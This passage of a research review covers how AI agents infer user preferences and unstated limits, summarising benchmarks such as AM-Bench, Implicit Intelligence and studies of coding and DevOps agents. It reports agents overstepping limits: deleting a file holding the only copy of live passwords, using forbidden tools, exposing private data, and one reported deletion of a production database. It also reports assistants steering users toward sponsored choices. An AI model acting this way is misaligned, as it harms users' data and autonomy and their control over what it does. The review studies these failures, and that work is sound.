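People also express preferences as abstract values. A concrete preference such as "I need a vegan meal" corresponds to a filter on many sites, but the agent has to interpret a value such as "I try to be frugal" before it can act on it. Being frugal could mean choosing the lowest fare, or a more expensive one that Ines can change without paying again.

In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle the difference. They built replicas of six kinds of website, including a shop, a flight search and a hotel site, and set four web agents 14 tasks on them. In some runs, the instructions described the user by one of six values, such as frugality, tradition or universalism (concern for all people and for nature). In others, the instructions gave one of six concrete preferences, such as vegan food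 or luxury, and in the rest they gave neither. This produced 427 usable runs.

The agents mostly handled concrete preferences by listing steps and carrying them out, such as searching for "discount headphones" and applying a price filter. When the preference was a value, they more often reasoned first about what on the page might satisfy it. An agent shopping for someone who valued tradition decided to look for family-owned or long-established cafés, which is a reasonable interpretation but one of several. Universalism could be interpreted even more broadly, and the researchers accepted local businesses, eco-friendly products and longer-lasting ones as expressions of it.

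The agents often mentioned the user's value in their reasoning but didn't apply it when they chose. One said it would look for a traditional café, then filtered for ratings above four stars and took the first result. When the user valued frugality, agents buying headphones consistently picked the first pair with a discount badge, although comparable pairs without a badge cost less. Badges also shortened the search. With a value in its instructions, the agent built on GPT-4o averaged 5.9 steps on tasks without promotional badges and 2.6 on tasks with them. Some of that gap may come from differences between the tasks, since only six of the 14 had badges, but the gap remained when the researchers controlled for the type of task.

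Agents can also fail to meet concrete preferences. One agent looking for somewhere vegan chose a café because a review contained the word "vegetarian". It understood the preference, but the page gave poor evidence of whether the café met it.

When the agents were given no value or preference, they leaned towards cheap and popular options. On average, they chose headphones at the 9th percentile of price and milk at the 28th. These figures come from only 55 runs of models that are now old, so the exact numbers matter little. But the lean towards cheap options agrees with Google Research's report that untrained models tend to assume everyone wants the cheapest option. If Ines says nothing about comfort, an agent like these will probably send her through Zurich.

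### Stating a preference or showing it

Ines could write her agent a paragraph about how she likes to travel, or let it look at her past bookings. Ellis and Huang ran the cleanest comparison so far of these two approaches, using choices between lotteries that differ only in sums of money and their probabilities.

The data came from 267 adults in the United States. Each person first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Two pairs were easy, five were hard, and six tested for a well-known inconsistency described below. Each person then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them, with their own 13 choices on screen and at least a minute to write. Finally, they made 13 new choices between similar lotteries. Their bonus could depend on any of these choices, including those the agents made for them, so they had a reason to write a useful prompt.

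The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 a person's first 13 choices and another copy the person's prompt, then had both predict the 13 new choices.

| What the agent had | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

An agent that knew nothing about the person scored 65%. The prompt added six percentage points to that and the choices added nine, so the choices won by three points, half the prompt's own gain. Two choices were enough to match the prompt, provided they came from the hard or inconsistency-testing pairs. Almost everyone answers the easy pairs the same way, so they give little evidence about any one person. A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices scored 75%, which suggests that Claude used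 most of the information in them.

The prompts seem to have been the weak point. Claude wrote much better ones from the same choices, averaging 1,546 characters against 239 for the originals. The gap between the agent with the prompt and the agent with the choices was also wider for people whose choices violated expected utility theory, the usual theory of rational risk-taking. For example, many people prefer a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. (The amounts are illustrative.) The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so under the theory the preference should not flip. Each such inconsistency was associated with a 4.1-point drop in accuracy for the agent with the prompt, but only a 2.6-point drop for the agent with the choices. People who weigh certainty this way may have trouble explaining it, even though their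 choices show it.

The results varied widely between people. The agent with the choices did better for 46% of them, the agent with the prompt did better for 28%, and the two tied for 27%. Before making their new choices, the participants had picked which agent should decide for them. Among those for whom the agents differed, 56% picked the better one, which is not reliably better than chance. The wrong picks came from mistaken expectations about which agent would do better rather than from carelessness, since 82% picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other.

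In the flight-description game of Lin, Fried and colleagues, people's words predicted their preferences better than the flights they referred to did, the opposite of the lottery result. The most likely explanation is that the researchers gave players their preferences as a list of flight features, which was easy to put into words. People have no such list for their attitudes to risk. The lottery experiment also gave choices an advantage, because the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones. People can also state preferences about situations that have never come up. Ines's past flights contain no evidence about whether she would share an apartment with colleagues, but she could say so in a short sentence.

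An agent will often have both kinds of evidence, and they will sometimes conflict. When the models had both a person's choices and their prompt, and these pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed it 49% of the time. Two agents with the same file on Ines could therefore book her different trips because their developers trained them differently.

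### People are poor judges of agents that represent them

Asking people whether an agent understands them is a doubtful test if they can't tell which of two agents understands them better. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) looked at this with 12 people in the United Kingdom, using household energy, a subject few of them had thought about much.

Each participant filled in a survey on their values, personality and home, and a language model used the responses to write a description of the participant. In an hour-long interview, participants corrected the description, compared their agent's answers with their own on three scenarios, and refined the description where the answers differed greatly. The participants and their agents then separately answered new questions. Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well.

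The agents did less well when their answers were examined separately. Some agents agreed in direction with their person on every question, while others disagreed on nearly all of them. People sometimes answered "neither", but no agent did, and the agents gave "strong" answers more often. The agents' answers were also similar to one another. On a question that called for a number, they clustered around the middle of the scale, while the participants' answers varied widely. Agents agreed with their person most on questions where the participants agreed among themselves, which were the questions where a personal description mattered least.

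Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". Participants saw their agent fail only until they fixed it, and they never saw how it handled questions outside the interview. Seeing their own details go in may have made fairly general answers seem personal, and people tend to like things they have helped build. Some also preferred the agent's answer to their own. One man who opposed automated control of his appliances decided, after reading his agent's response, that his real objection was to control by a third party.

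A sample of twelve people is too small to show how common any of this is. Fell also points out that a person's answer to an unfamiliar question may vary from one week to the next, so the later survey isn't a fixed standard for judging the agent's accuracy. One participant opposed a discounted energy tariff for poorer households in the interview, and the agent's description included this view. In the survey, the participant was neutral about a similar proposal, while the agent still opposed it, consistent with its description.

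### Asking for what is missing

When an agent has neither a good description nor a record of choices, it can ask the user. Li and colleagues tested how well 21 models do this. They built 10,000 scenarios by pairing problems from ten existing tests with simulated users who each had hidden preferences about how to receive the answer. The tests ranged from competition mathematics to everyday social reasoning. The simulated users answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and the model could take up to five turns.

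Each model worked under three conditions. In one it knew nothing about the user and gave a generic answer, in another it had to discover the preferences by asking, and in the third it received the full list. The score for discovery is the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{discovery} - \text{generic}}{\text{full list} - \text{generic}}$$

A negative score means that the model would have served the user better by asking nothing. Scores were negative in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and test (29.0%).

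The models asked only about one and a half questions on average, and those that asked more tended to do better. But when the researchers fixed the number of questions, extra ones helped only in social reasoning and made results worse in mathematics and science. Preferences also reduced accuracy, from 65.2% correct answers with no preferences to 61.8% when the models had the full list and 60.1% when they had to ask. Since the hidden preferences concerned the style of an explanation and not its content, these findings are better evidence about agents' skill at asking than about preferences for results.

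*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the Munich trip example, with simulated users who want recommendations. One user wants restaurant suggestions for a visit to Mumbai and avoids spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisines, then the style of restaurant, then dietary restrictions, and learned about the spice preference from the third question. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, asked about cuisines, regions of India, dishes from one region and then festivals, and learned about it from the fifth question. Starting with broad questions worked better, because a narrow question commits the agent to a line of enquiry that may have nothing to do with what the person cares about.

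Success depended heavily on the topic. With three hidden preferences, the models satisfied all of them about 90% of the time on medical questions and 20% to 50% of the time in shopping. The most common errors were neglecting a learned preference later in the conversation and applying it only partly in the final answer. The models were small even for 2025, so the rates are probably out of date. In a related task, summarising texts, success rose from 64–80% to 80–100% when the simulated user could comment on drafts as well as answer questions. This suggests showing Ines a draft itinerary early, although real people may comment less diligently than simulated ones.

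Writing preferences down is one remedy for losing them. Hyk and Saisubramanian's system, CLIPR, turns a short conversation into numbered rules:

1. It examines sample requests and their possible answers for attributes on which the answers differ and the user has not yet expressed a view.
2. It asks about one of these at a time, until it judges that it knows enough or runs out of questions.
3. It writes the rules, and consults them for every later decision.
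4. It tracks how often the user accepts its decisions. If accuracy in a recent batch falls more than 1.5 standard deviations below its running average, the system considers asking the user again.
5. It adopts a revised set of rules only if the new set does at least as well as the old one on the decisions since the last revision.

One participant in their study told the system that she wanted drinks cold and avoided caffeine after 2 p.m. She also said that she was on a diet but liked sweet things, "so fruit beats chips". The resulting rules were to always serve drinks cold, avoid caffeine after lunch, and prefer healthier snacks to indulgent ones. These rules are short and easy to check, but slightly wrong. "After lunch" is not the same as after 2 p.m., and the rules omit her liking for sweet things, so the agent has no basis for choosing between an apple and a plain rice cake.

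In simulation, CLIPR picked the preferred action 83.3%, 47.8% and 67.1% of the time on three sets of household tasks. On the first, this was about as good as giving a model worked examples with the right answers (82.8%), and on the other two it beat every alternative. It made up to 96% fewer language model calls than CIPHER, a method that learns from each correction. Rules written by one model usually worked for another, so someone who changes agents could usually keep them. When a simulated user deliberately gave misleading answers, the final check rejected 25 of the 33 proposed revisions.

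Hyk and Saisubramanian then tested CLIPR with 30 people. On kitchen tasks like those the conversation had covered, it chose correctly 84.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for GATE, a method that asks similar questions but keeps the raw transcript, and 61.4% for CIPHER. On unfamiliar tasks its lead over GATE was smaller, at 87.3% to 85.3%. Nearly all the participants agreed that the rules represented their preferences accurately, but given Fell's study, their agreement should carry less weight than the accuracy figures. CLIPR requires the user to accept or correct each decision, and it assumes that her preferences don't change.

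### When there is no preference to find

People often don't know what they want, but all of these methods assume that they do and that the agent only has to find it out. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who wants help with a personal essay and finds the first draft's tone wrong. The assistant asks what tone she would like, and she isn't sure. She realises that she wants something revealing but restrained only after seeing a second draft that is too emotional and a third that is too distant.

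They model this with a set $I_t$ of the wishes the person has formed by turn $t$, and a set $\mathcal{R}(I_t)$ of more specific wishes that she could form next. After the assistant's response $r_t$, her wishes become

$$I_{t+1} = I_t \cup E(r_t)$$

where $E(r_t)$ is the part of $\mathcal{R}(I_t)$ that the response brings out, either by asking about a wish directly or by showing her something that satisfies it. She can put into words only what is already in $I_t$. "What kind of pet should be in the story?" gets nowhere with somebody who has not yet thought of a cat, but a draft with a cat in it might.

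Kim and colleagues trained small models on simulated users of this kind, rewarding the models each time a user formed a new wish. The models learned to offer several options when the user was vague and to refine one when the user was specific. In a trial with 75 people, 84% of those who used the trained model rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% of those who used the untrained model. With about 25 people in each group, the difference is roughly one person. The simulations give stronger support, but they were built on the theory they were used to test.

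In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that agents should help people construct preferences, and that a clarifying question is often the wrong tool. They borrow from economics a distinction between three kinds of product feature.

| Kind of feature | What the person needs before she has a preference | On the Munich trip |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Only a question | The most she will pay for a hotel |
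| Experience | Examples to react to | Whether a hotel looks pleasant or dreary |
| Credence | An explanation | Whether both flights of a connection are on one ticket |

Ines may have no opinion about the last of these until someone explains that, with separate tickets, a delay on the first flight can mean she has to buy a new ticket for the second, but then she is likely to have a firm opinion.

To test the idea, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people ten questions about a sweater they imagined buying. Participants could answer, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone needed help with at least one feature. Examples led to a stated preference 85% of the time and explanations 75%. People differed in which features they found obscure, so an agent can't rely on a fixed list of things to explain. Some of the stated preferences may have been hasty, and the study did not check whether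 people kept to them.

Their benchmark, CoShop, applies this to shopping for clothes, films and books. Each of its 300 simulated shoppers has a target item that a real customer bought or rated highly, but at first the shopper is aware of only a few of the features that make it right. The agent talks with the shopper for up to five turns, then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper picks one based only on the preferences formed so far, and the pair succeeds if the chosen item is the target.

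Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it was given the full list of a shopper's preferences at the start, and 27.6% of the time when it had to develop them in conversation. In that setting, no agent's success rate exceeded 56% in any of the three domains, and none developed more than 54% of a shopper's preferences. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% when a question was enough to bring out any preference and 27.7% when some needed examples or explanations.

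The transcripts show why. The agents asked plenty of questions, but none explained technical features unprompted. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to ask shoppers to confirm things they had already said. When agents showed examples, they tended to describe the features the shopper already knew about. Replacing these descriptions with complete ones raised GPT-4.1-mini's average success from 36% to 46% without any change to the model, so this problem looks fixable.

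CoShop sorts attributes by purchase history, so it treats a book's author as something that all 100 of its simulated readers need explained. This is hard to believe, since real readers ask for new books by particular authors, and it probably makes the book task harder than real life. It is also odd that the simulated shoppers never change their minds.

A deeper problem is that the shoppers don't really construct their preferences, because each shopper's target fixes in advance what they will turn out to want. The agent can reveal a preference but can't create one, so neither simulation can detect an agent that talks its user into something. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this restriction in their model, and say that people who start with no direction at all give the assistant more influence over what they end up wanting.

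### When help becomes steering

Experiments with real shoppers show how large that influence can be. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose an e-book from a selection in which a random 20% were sponsored. When a chat assistant only listed the sponsored books first, people chose one 26.8% of the time. When it argued for them, people chose one 55.5% of the time, even though the books were labeled "Sponsored" and participants knew the assistant would promote some of them.

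Afterwards, the participants could keep their book or exchange it for a dollar. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) notes that, by this measure, persuasion did not significantly lower the value of what people had chosen. Perhaps the sponsored books were as good as the others, in which case little harm was done. But an assistant that persuades someone to choose a book may also persuade her that it is worth keeping, so her later valuation doesn't show whether the assistant helped her find a preference or gave her one.

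The same paper considers a less noticeable way to steer the result, by choosing which questions the agent asks. Suppose an agent asks Ines how much she cares about a free cabin bag but never asks about legroom. Even if she answers honestly and the agent follows her answers exactly, the airline with free bags wins. The paper tests this on synthetic data, so it offers no evidence of how often the method works on people or whether any company uses it.

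An agent that explains to Ines what separate tickets mean for a late connection is plainly helping her, even though the explanation changes what she wants, because it gives her a true and relevant fact that she can weigh for herself. The agent is steering her when it picks facts, examples or questions to lead her toward a particular choice. A developer could test for steering by varying the order of examples and questions across similar users. If the users' final preferences depend heavily on the order, the agent is supplying much of the content of those preferences.

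Steering in this sense needs a motive, but a similar effect can occur without one. Nobody paid the agents in Fell's study to favour slower charging of electric cars when renewable power is scarce. Yet whenever an agent and its person took opposite sides on that proposal, the agent was for it and the person against. Each participant saw only their own agent, so none of them could have noticed the pattern. If people tend to move towards their agents' views, as a few did in the interviews, thousands of households could move the same way, each believing that its agent had only expressed the household's own view well.

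## Preferences about what the agent must leave alone

When Ines asks for a trip to Munich, she doesn't mention that she would object if the agent moved her other meetings, took last year's itineraries out of their folder, or went into her team's shared calendar. These limit preferences are harder to learn than preferences about flights and hotels, because people seldom state them and an agent can violate them while booking exactly the trip Ines wanted.

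### Why people leave limits out

A request describes a change. Ines has no flight yet, so she asks for one. The things she wants left alone are already as she wants them, and *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) points out that people easily forget to mention wishes that the world already satisfies. Even someone who remembered to mention such wishes could not list them all. AI researchers call a version of this difficulty the frame problem, in which a complete description of an action has to include everything the action leaves unchanged, which is nearly everything.

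Silence about a limit is therefore very weak evidence that the user doesn't have one. As an invented example, suppose that 95% of travellers who would mind having a meeting moved don't mention this in their request, and neither do 99% of those who wouldn't mind. If an agent starts with a probability of 0.80 that Ines would mind, then by Bayes' rule it should still put it at 0.79 after reading a request that doesn't mention her meetings. The agent has no good reason to treat her silence as permission to move them.

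An agent that breaks a limit can usually still finish its task. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents, in casual language, to tidy a folder of five files. Two files were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and the fifth was an old settings file that held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted the settings file, and one of them, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files. By the usual test of success, even that agent completed the task, because the rubbish was gone.

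### Finishing the work and breaking the rules

The most thorough measurement of this problem is AM-Bench, which Huang and colleagues published in October 2026. They adapted 48 practical tasks from two existing benchmarks. The tasks include scheduling a customer meeting, setting permissions on a shared directory and compiling a sales report. For each task they wrote one complete instruction and six weakened ones. Each weakened instruction either left out the goal, the constraints or the context (the inputs, sources and working details), or made one of them ambiguous.

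Five models were each run in four harnesses (a harness is the software that gives a model its context and runs its tools). Each pairing attempted every version of every task three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run counted as complete if it produced the required result by the required steps, and as compliant if it broke none of the constraints in the complete instruction, even those the agent had never seen.

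| Instruction | Complete | Compliant | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything specified | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals reduced completion by 57.2 percentage points and unclear context reduced it by 51.3. Unclear constraints reduced completion by only 2.1 points but reduced compliance by 73.0. When the constraints were missing, agents finished slightly more often than with the complete instruction, but every run that finished broke at least one of the missing constraints.

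Huang and colleagues looked closely at one pairing of model and harness, GLM-5.3 in Codex. This agent could finish the tasks without the forbidden tools, but it called a forbidden tool in 0.7% of runs with the complete instruction, 57.0% when the constraints were ambiguous and 99.3% when they were missing.

The 4.7% compliance figure is weaker evidence of overstepping than it seems. In the scheduling task, the complete instruction forbids opening protected profiles and "validation packets", and the tool descriptions label them private and unnecessary. The version with missing constraints drops the ban, describes the same tools neutrally, and tells the agent to use any readiness or validation material that seems useful, so an agent that opens the packet is arguably following instructions. The ambiguous version is a fairer test because it still bans anything clearly secret, although its tool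 descriptions present the forbidden material as part of submitting the work. In this version, agents complied less than half the time. This is good evidence that they tend to go ahead when in doubt, but it can't show how often they would overstep with ordinary users. Many of the constraints also concern protected data, so the results are more relevant to agents snooping in private material than to agents moving meetings.

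An agent that is unsure of a limit could ask. Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have achieved. For compliance, the estimate for each run is

$$S^{\text{clar}} = (1 - C)\,S + C\,F$$

where $S$ is 1 if the run complied and 0 if it didn't, $C$ is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if it didn't, and $F$ is the average compliance of the same model and harness on the same task with the complete instruction. In other words, a run with a question gets the result the agent would probably have had if it had known everything from the start, and a run without one keeps its actual result.

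On this estimate, compliance rises from 46.6% to 50.8% with ambiguous constraints and from 4.7% to 9.4% with missing ones, and the two new rates average 30.1%. Most violations remain because the agents asked the user a question in only 5.8% of runs with ambiguous constraints and 4.9% of runs with missing ones. With missing constraints, the estimated gain is 4.7 points, so nearly every question would have led to a compliant run. The estimate probably overstates even these small gains, because it treats an agent that asks as starting afresh. An agent that opens a private profile and then asks whether it may do so has already broken the rule.

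When the goal was missing, agents asked in 31.8% of runs. The rates probably differ because an agent without a goal soon gets stuck, while an agent without a limit has a clear next step and nothing to prompt a question. The harness also mattered. NullClaw produced far more questions than the other three harnesses, but even the NullClaw pairing that asked most often did so in only 29% of the runs with ambiguous constraints.

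Stating the constraints clearly worked very well in these tasks, where agents could do the work without breaking them. It works less well when the task can't be done without breaking a constraint. In the security tasks of *ScopeBench* (2026), agents could reach the goal only by crossing a stated boundary, and they crossed it in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model.

### The wording and scope of the request

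People state few of their limits, so an agent has to infer the rest, starting with the request itself. A request normally permits what it asks for and the steps that plainly follow from it. "Book my trip" covers paying for a flight but not moving a call to make room for it, and a request to compare hotels doesn't cover booking one. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models can spot unsafe steps in records of agents' work, uses the hotel case as its example of an action the user never authorised. It distinguishes this from doing an authorised thing carelessly, such as making a requested transfer without confirming the account and the amount.

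How well this works depends on how the request is worded. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tested it on DevOps, the work of building and running live software systems, where mistakes can do serious damage. Earlier that year, an agent that was reportedly working on a company's test environment deleted the company's production database and its backups.

The study used 69 kinds of task based on documented incidents and tool behaviour, such as deleting stale branches of code or rolling back a release. Each task had 32 versions of its instruction, making 2,208 in all. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and whether the work affected a contained system or a shared one. The environment and the correct action stayed the same across all versions of a task. Five combinations of model and harness carried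 out the instructions with nobody approving their steps, and a program compared the system before and after to identify changes.

When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of cases, depending on the combination. Across all runs, including those where the agent stopped or asked, the range was 27.0% to 46.3%. The next table gives the share of actions that did the right thing and nothing more.

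| What varied in the instruction | Clearest wording, or contained system | Vaguest wording, or shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Which object to change | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| What to do | 50.9% | 29.4% |
| How far a mistake would spread | 42.4% | 43.0% |

The 8.6% is unsurprising, because if somebody says "delete the old one" and several things fit, most guesses will be wrong. The problem is that the agents guessed at all. With the vaguest targets, even the most cautious combination acted in 36.4% of runs, and the boldest acted in 81.3%. The last row of the table is more worrying. A careful person would slow down before touching a system that others depend on, but the agents acted almost as often on shared systems (64.0% of runs) as on contained ones (65.5%).

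Some of these agents asked questions much more often than those in AM-Bench. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 asked in 44.5% of runs, although one combination asked in only 1.7%. Questions became more common as the target became vaguer, but not as the stakes rose. Ji and colleagues suggest that when the target is missing, the agent has something definite to ask about because it can see the candidates. The agent has no such list when a limit is missing, which fits the low rates of questions that Huang and colleagues found. The models were small or mid-sized. Only one action counted as correct in each task, so some of the violations may have been defensible.

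Even a precise request can fail to specify what the agent must leave alone, because it names an object but not everything connected to it. Agents exceeded the necessary scope in 14.4% of runs on tasks such as closing issues in a project tracker, and in 77.2% of runs on tasks involving shared infrastructure, such as alerts and quotas. For example, an agent asked to silence one alert may edit a rule that controls every alert. The infrastructure figure comes from only a few tasks, but the mechanism is plausible.

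People can state the scope of a task themselves. Qu and colleagues gave Claude Code 76 tasks with and without a paragraph stating what the user had agreed to. Across three models, 0% to 3.9% of runs included an out-of-scope action with the paragraph, compared with 15.8% to 21.1% without it. For one of the models, removing the paragraph raised the share by 17.1 percentage points on these tasks, but by only 2.6 points on a larger set that also varied in other ways. So the paragraph seems to help a lot in sensitive cases and only a little on average.

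The choice of harness mattered more. In the larger set, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and 1.1% inside OpenHands, a harness that asks before continuing. A developer can therefore make an agent much more likely to respect unstated limits without changing the model, but users will be interrupted more often.

### Shared norms

If silence leaves the agent's belief roughly unchanged, the initial belief matters a lot. Much of it comes from norms, meaning what nearly everyone would expect in the situation. For example, Ines has never told anyone not to destroy the only copy of a contract, but anyone who works with her would know not to.

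*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, February 2026) tested whether agents meet such expectations. It used 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone, divided into four categories.

| Category | What the user asks for | What the user expects without saying so | Best pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reasoning | Do Not Disturb, during a medical appointment | Emergency contacts can still get through | 51.4% |
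| Catastrophic risk | Deleting old documents to free up space | Active projects and files without a backup survive | 50.0% |
| Privacy and security | Forwarding an email thread to a new vendor | The vendor doesn't see internal comments on pricing | 47.8% |
| Accessibility | Help for a user with impaired vision in setting up a video call | Larger text, high contrast and voice guidance | 48.5% |

The catastrophic-risk and privacy scenarios are mostly about limits on what the agent may do. The other two categories more often require the agent to do something extra, so they are closer to preferences about the result.

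An agent could discover the relevant facts by looking around the phone, but it couldn't ask the user anything. It passed a scenario only if it met every criterion, usually three to five. GPT-5.2-pro did best overall, passing 48.3% of scenarios and meeting 72.7% of the criteria per scenario on average. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on catastrophic risk.

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on a later leaderboard, Labelbox's *Implicit intelligence*, with 53.2%. More reasoning effort did not reliably help. It raised the score of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 18.2 points but lowered that of GPT-5.4 by 5.1. Labelbox, the data company where Sirdeshmukh and Wetter work, dates the list to 10 March 2026, so it excludes newer models, the best of which may do considerably better.

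Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had a model revise each scenario until another model failed it, and kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. This makes the benchmark useful for comparing models, but it guarantees low scores, so these scores don't measure how often agents fail in daily use.

Two experts also had to agree that people would generally share each unstated requirement. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter concede that the requirements may still not match what people of other cultures, ages and technical backgrounds expect. The problem is smaller for irreversible damage, which almost everyone wants to avoid, than for the everyday limits of someone like Ines. In some offices anybody may move an internal call, while in others doing so would cause a quarrel. The agent can use a norm to make its first guess about her calendar, but it needs evidence about Ines and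 her office to improve that guess.

### Earlier corrections

Some of that evidence comes from the times she has stopped the agent. Suppose it was about to move her Friday call with a supplier, and she switched it off. The agent should also treat this as evidence against similar plans in future, as Jeon and colleagues argue.

It is hard for the agent to decide which plans are similar. Ines may object to moving any meeting, or only calls with suppliers, or anything on a Friday. She would have stopped the agent in each case, so her intervention makes all three explanations more likely without changing their relative odds. The agent can tell them apart only by seeing how she reacts to a different case, such as moving a team meeting on a Tuesday. Until then, it has to rely on its first guess. If it learns too narrow a rule, it will annoy her again, but too broad a rule may cause it to miss a good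 flight to protect a meeting she would gladly have moved.

Corrections also come late. Ines can correct the agent only when it has crossed a limit or is visibly about to, and a correction is little use once the agent has deleted her only copy of something. If she says nothing, she may be content or may not have noticed yet. And if the agent has stopped touching her calendar, she has no occasion to say that she wouldn't have minded. Over time it may add more and more limits and seldom drop one, unless she complains that it has become too timid.

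### The current state of the world

An agent can also learn about limits from how people have left things, as with the carpet that has no footprints. Somebody probably wants an arrangement that takes effort to create or preserve, such as the shoes lined up by a front door that Jeon and colleagues mention.

Shah and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm. In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The vase is intact, although Alice has been walking around the room for some time. If she didn't care about vases, she would probably have broken it by now.

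The robot's reasoning has four steps:

1. It considers many possible reward functions for Alice, each with its own weights $\theta$ on features such as broken vases and standing on the carpet.
2. For each one, it simulates what Alice might have done before the robot arrived, assuming that she usually chooses well but sometimes makes mistakes.
3. It adds up the probability of all the simulated histories that end in the state it now sees, $s_0$:

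$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} p(\text{history} \mid \theta)$$

4. It picks the weights that make $s_0$ most probable, after allowing for its prior beliefs about them, and adds them to the reward for the task, so that it heads for the door while avoiding the vase.

A calculation with invented numbers shows where the evidence comes from. Suppose someone who cares about the vase breaks it on 1% of walks past it, someone who doesn't care breaks it on 30%, and the robot initially considers the person equally likely to be either type.

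| What Alice has done | Chance of an intact vase if she cares | Chance if she doesn't | Belief that she cares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walked past once | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Walked past ten times | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Never gone near it | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Shah and colleagues compared the method with simpler rules in small grid worlds to test whether it did more than tell a robot to change nothing. One rule penalised any difference from the state in which the robot found things. In a room with a moving toy train, a robot following this rule broke the train at once, because a broken train stays in the same place. A second rule penalised making states harder to reach, and a robot following it left the train intact. But when the instruction didn't mention keeping the train running, neither rule let the robot use up a spare battery to do so. The robot that used the method to simulate the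 past saw that one battery was gone and the train was still running, inferred that Alice wanted it to run, and replaced the battery when needed.

The same reasoning applies to files. Suppose Ines has a folder of 140 receipts, each renamed by date and client and sorted by quarter. Receipts don't arrive like this, so someone probably arranged them on purpose. If she asks her agent to free up disk space, it should keep the names and the folders, even if merging everything would be simpler. Her downloads folder holds 900 files that still have their original names. Files end up like this when nobody organizes them, so the disorder isn't evidence that she wants it preserved, although she may still need some of the files.

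The inference can fail, as the last row of the vase table shows. Shah and colleagues tested a room where the vase stood far from Alice's route but directly on the robot's, and the robot broke it. When they withheld Alice's starting point, the robot considered more histories, including some in which she passed the vase, and it avoided the vase. The old password file in the tidying task is a similar case, since it may have survived because somebody is protecting it or because nobody has opened the folder for two years.

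The agent also has to know what would have happened without any human effort. A photo application that sorts pictures by date keeps a library tidy even if its owner has never thought about it. Shah and colleagues gave their robot a perfect model of how its world worked and a list of the features that might matter. No agent has such a model or list for a real computer, though edit histories often record who changed a file and when.

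The length of the simulated past also affects what the robot learns. The robot learned little if it assumed that Alice had been in the room only briefly. If it assumed too long a past, it still learned what to avoid, since a vase that survives for longer is stronger evidence of care, but it became worse at learning what she wanted done. Two apples in a basket suggest some interest in apples if Alice has been there for a short time, but hardly any if she has been there for a long time.

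A more basic difficulty is that the wishes an agent infers from the current state can conflict with its task. These wishes nearly always favour leaving things as they are, whereas a request is meant to change something. Shah and colleagues added the reward for the inferred wishes to the reward for the task and tuned the balance by hand. If the inferred wishes weigh too much, the agent will refuse to reorganise the receipts even when Ines asks it to, and if they weigh too little, it will break the vase. Shah and colleagues suggest that the agent might do better to point out the conflict and ask. They also doubt whether a robot should act on every wish it infers, since it may start picking apples when Alice has asked for something else.

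People also depend on things that nobody arranged. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which is there despite human activity rather than because of it. On a laptop, the equivalent might be an automatic backup that Ines doesn't know about. In a shared space, someone else may have put in the effort. A colleague may have spent an hour arranging the team calendar in a way that Ines dislikes, and the agent can't tell from the calendar alone which of them it should please.

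### Looking before acting

Most of these sources are useful only to an agent that looks for evidence. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 runs in which agents had met some but not all of the criteria and could have found the missing information. One common cause of failure was that the agent acted on what it saw first, without checking for things like calendar conflicts. Another was that it changed a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary.

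But an agent can also break a limit just by looking. Qu and colleagues count reading certain sensitive files without authorisation as a violation, even if the agent changes nothing. In the pairing that Huang and colleagues studied closely, 95% of the runs with missing constraints exposed sensitive data, often by opening material that sounded relevant to the job. An agent that reads everything Ines owns to learn what she wants left alone has probably already broken one of her limits.

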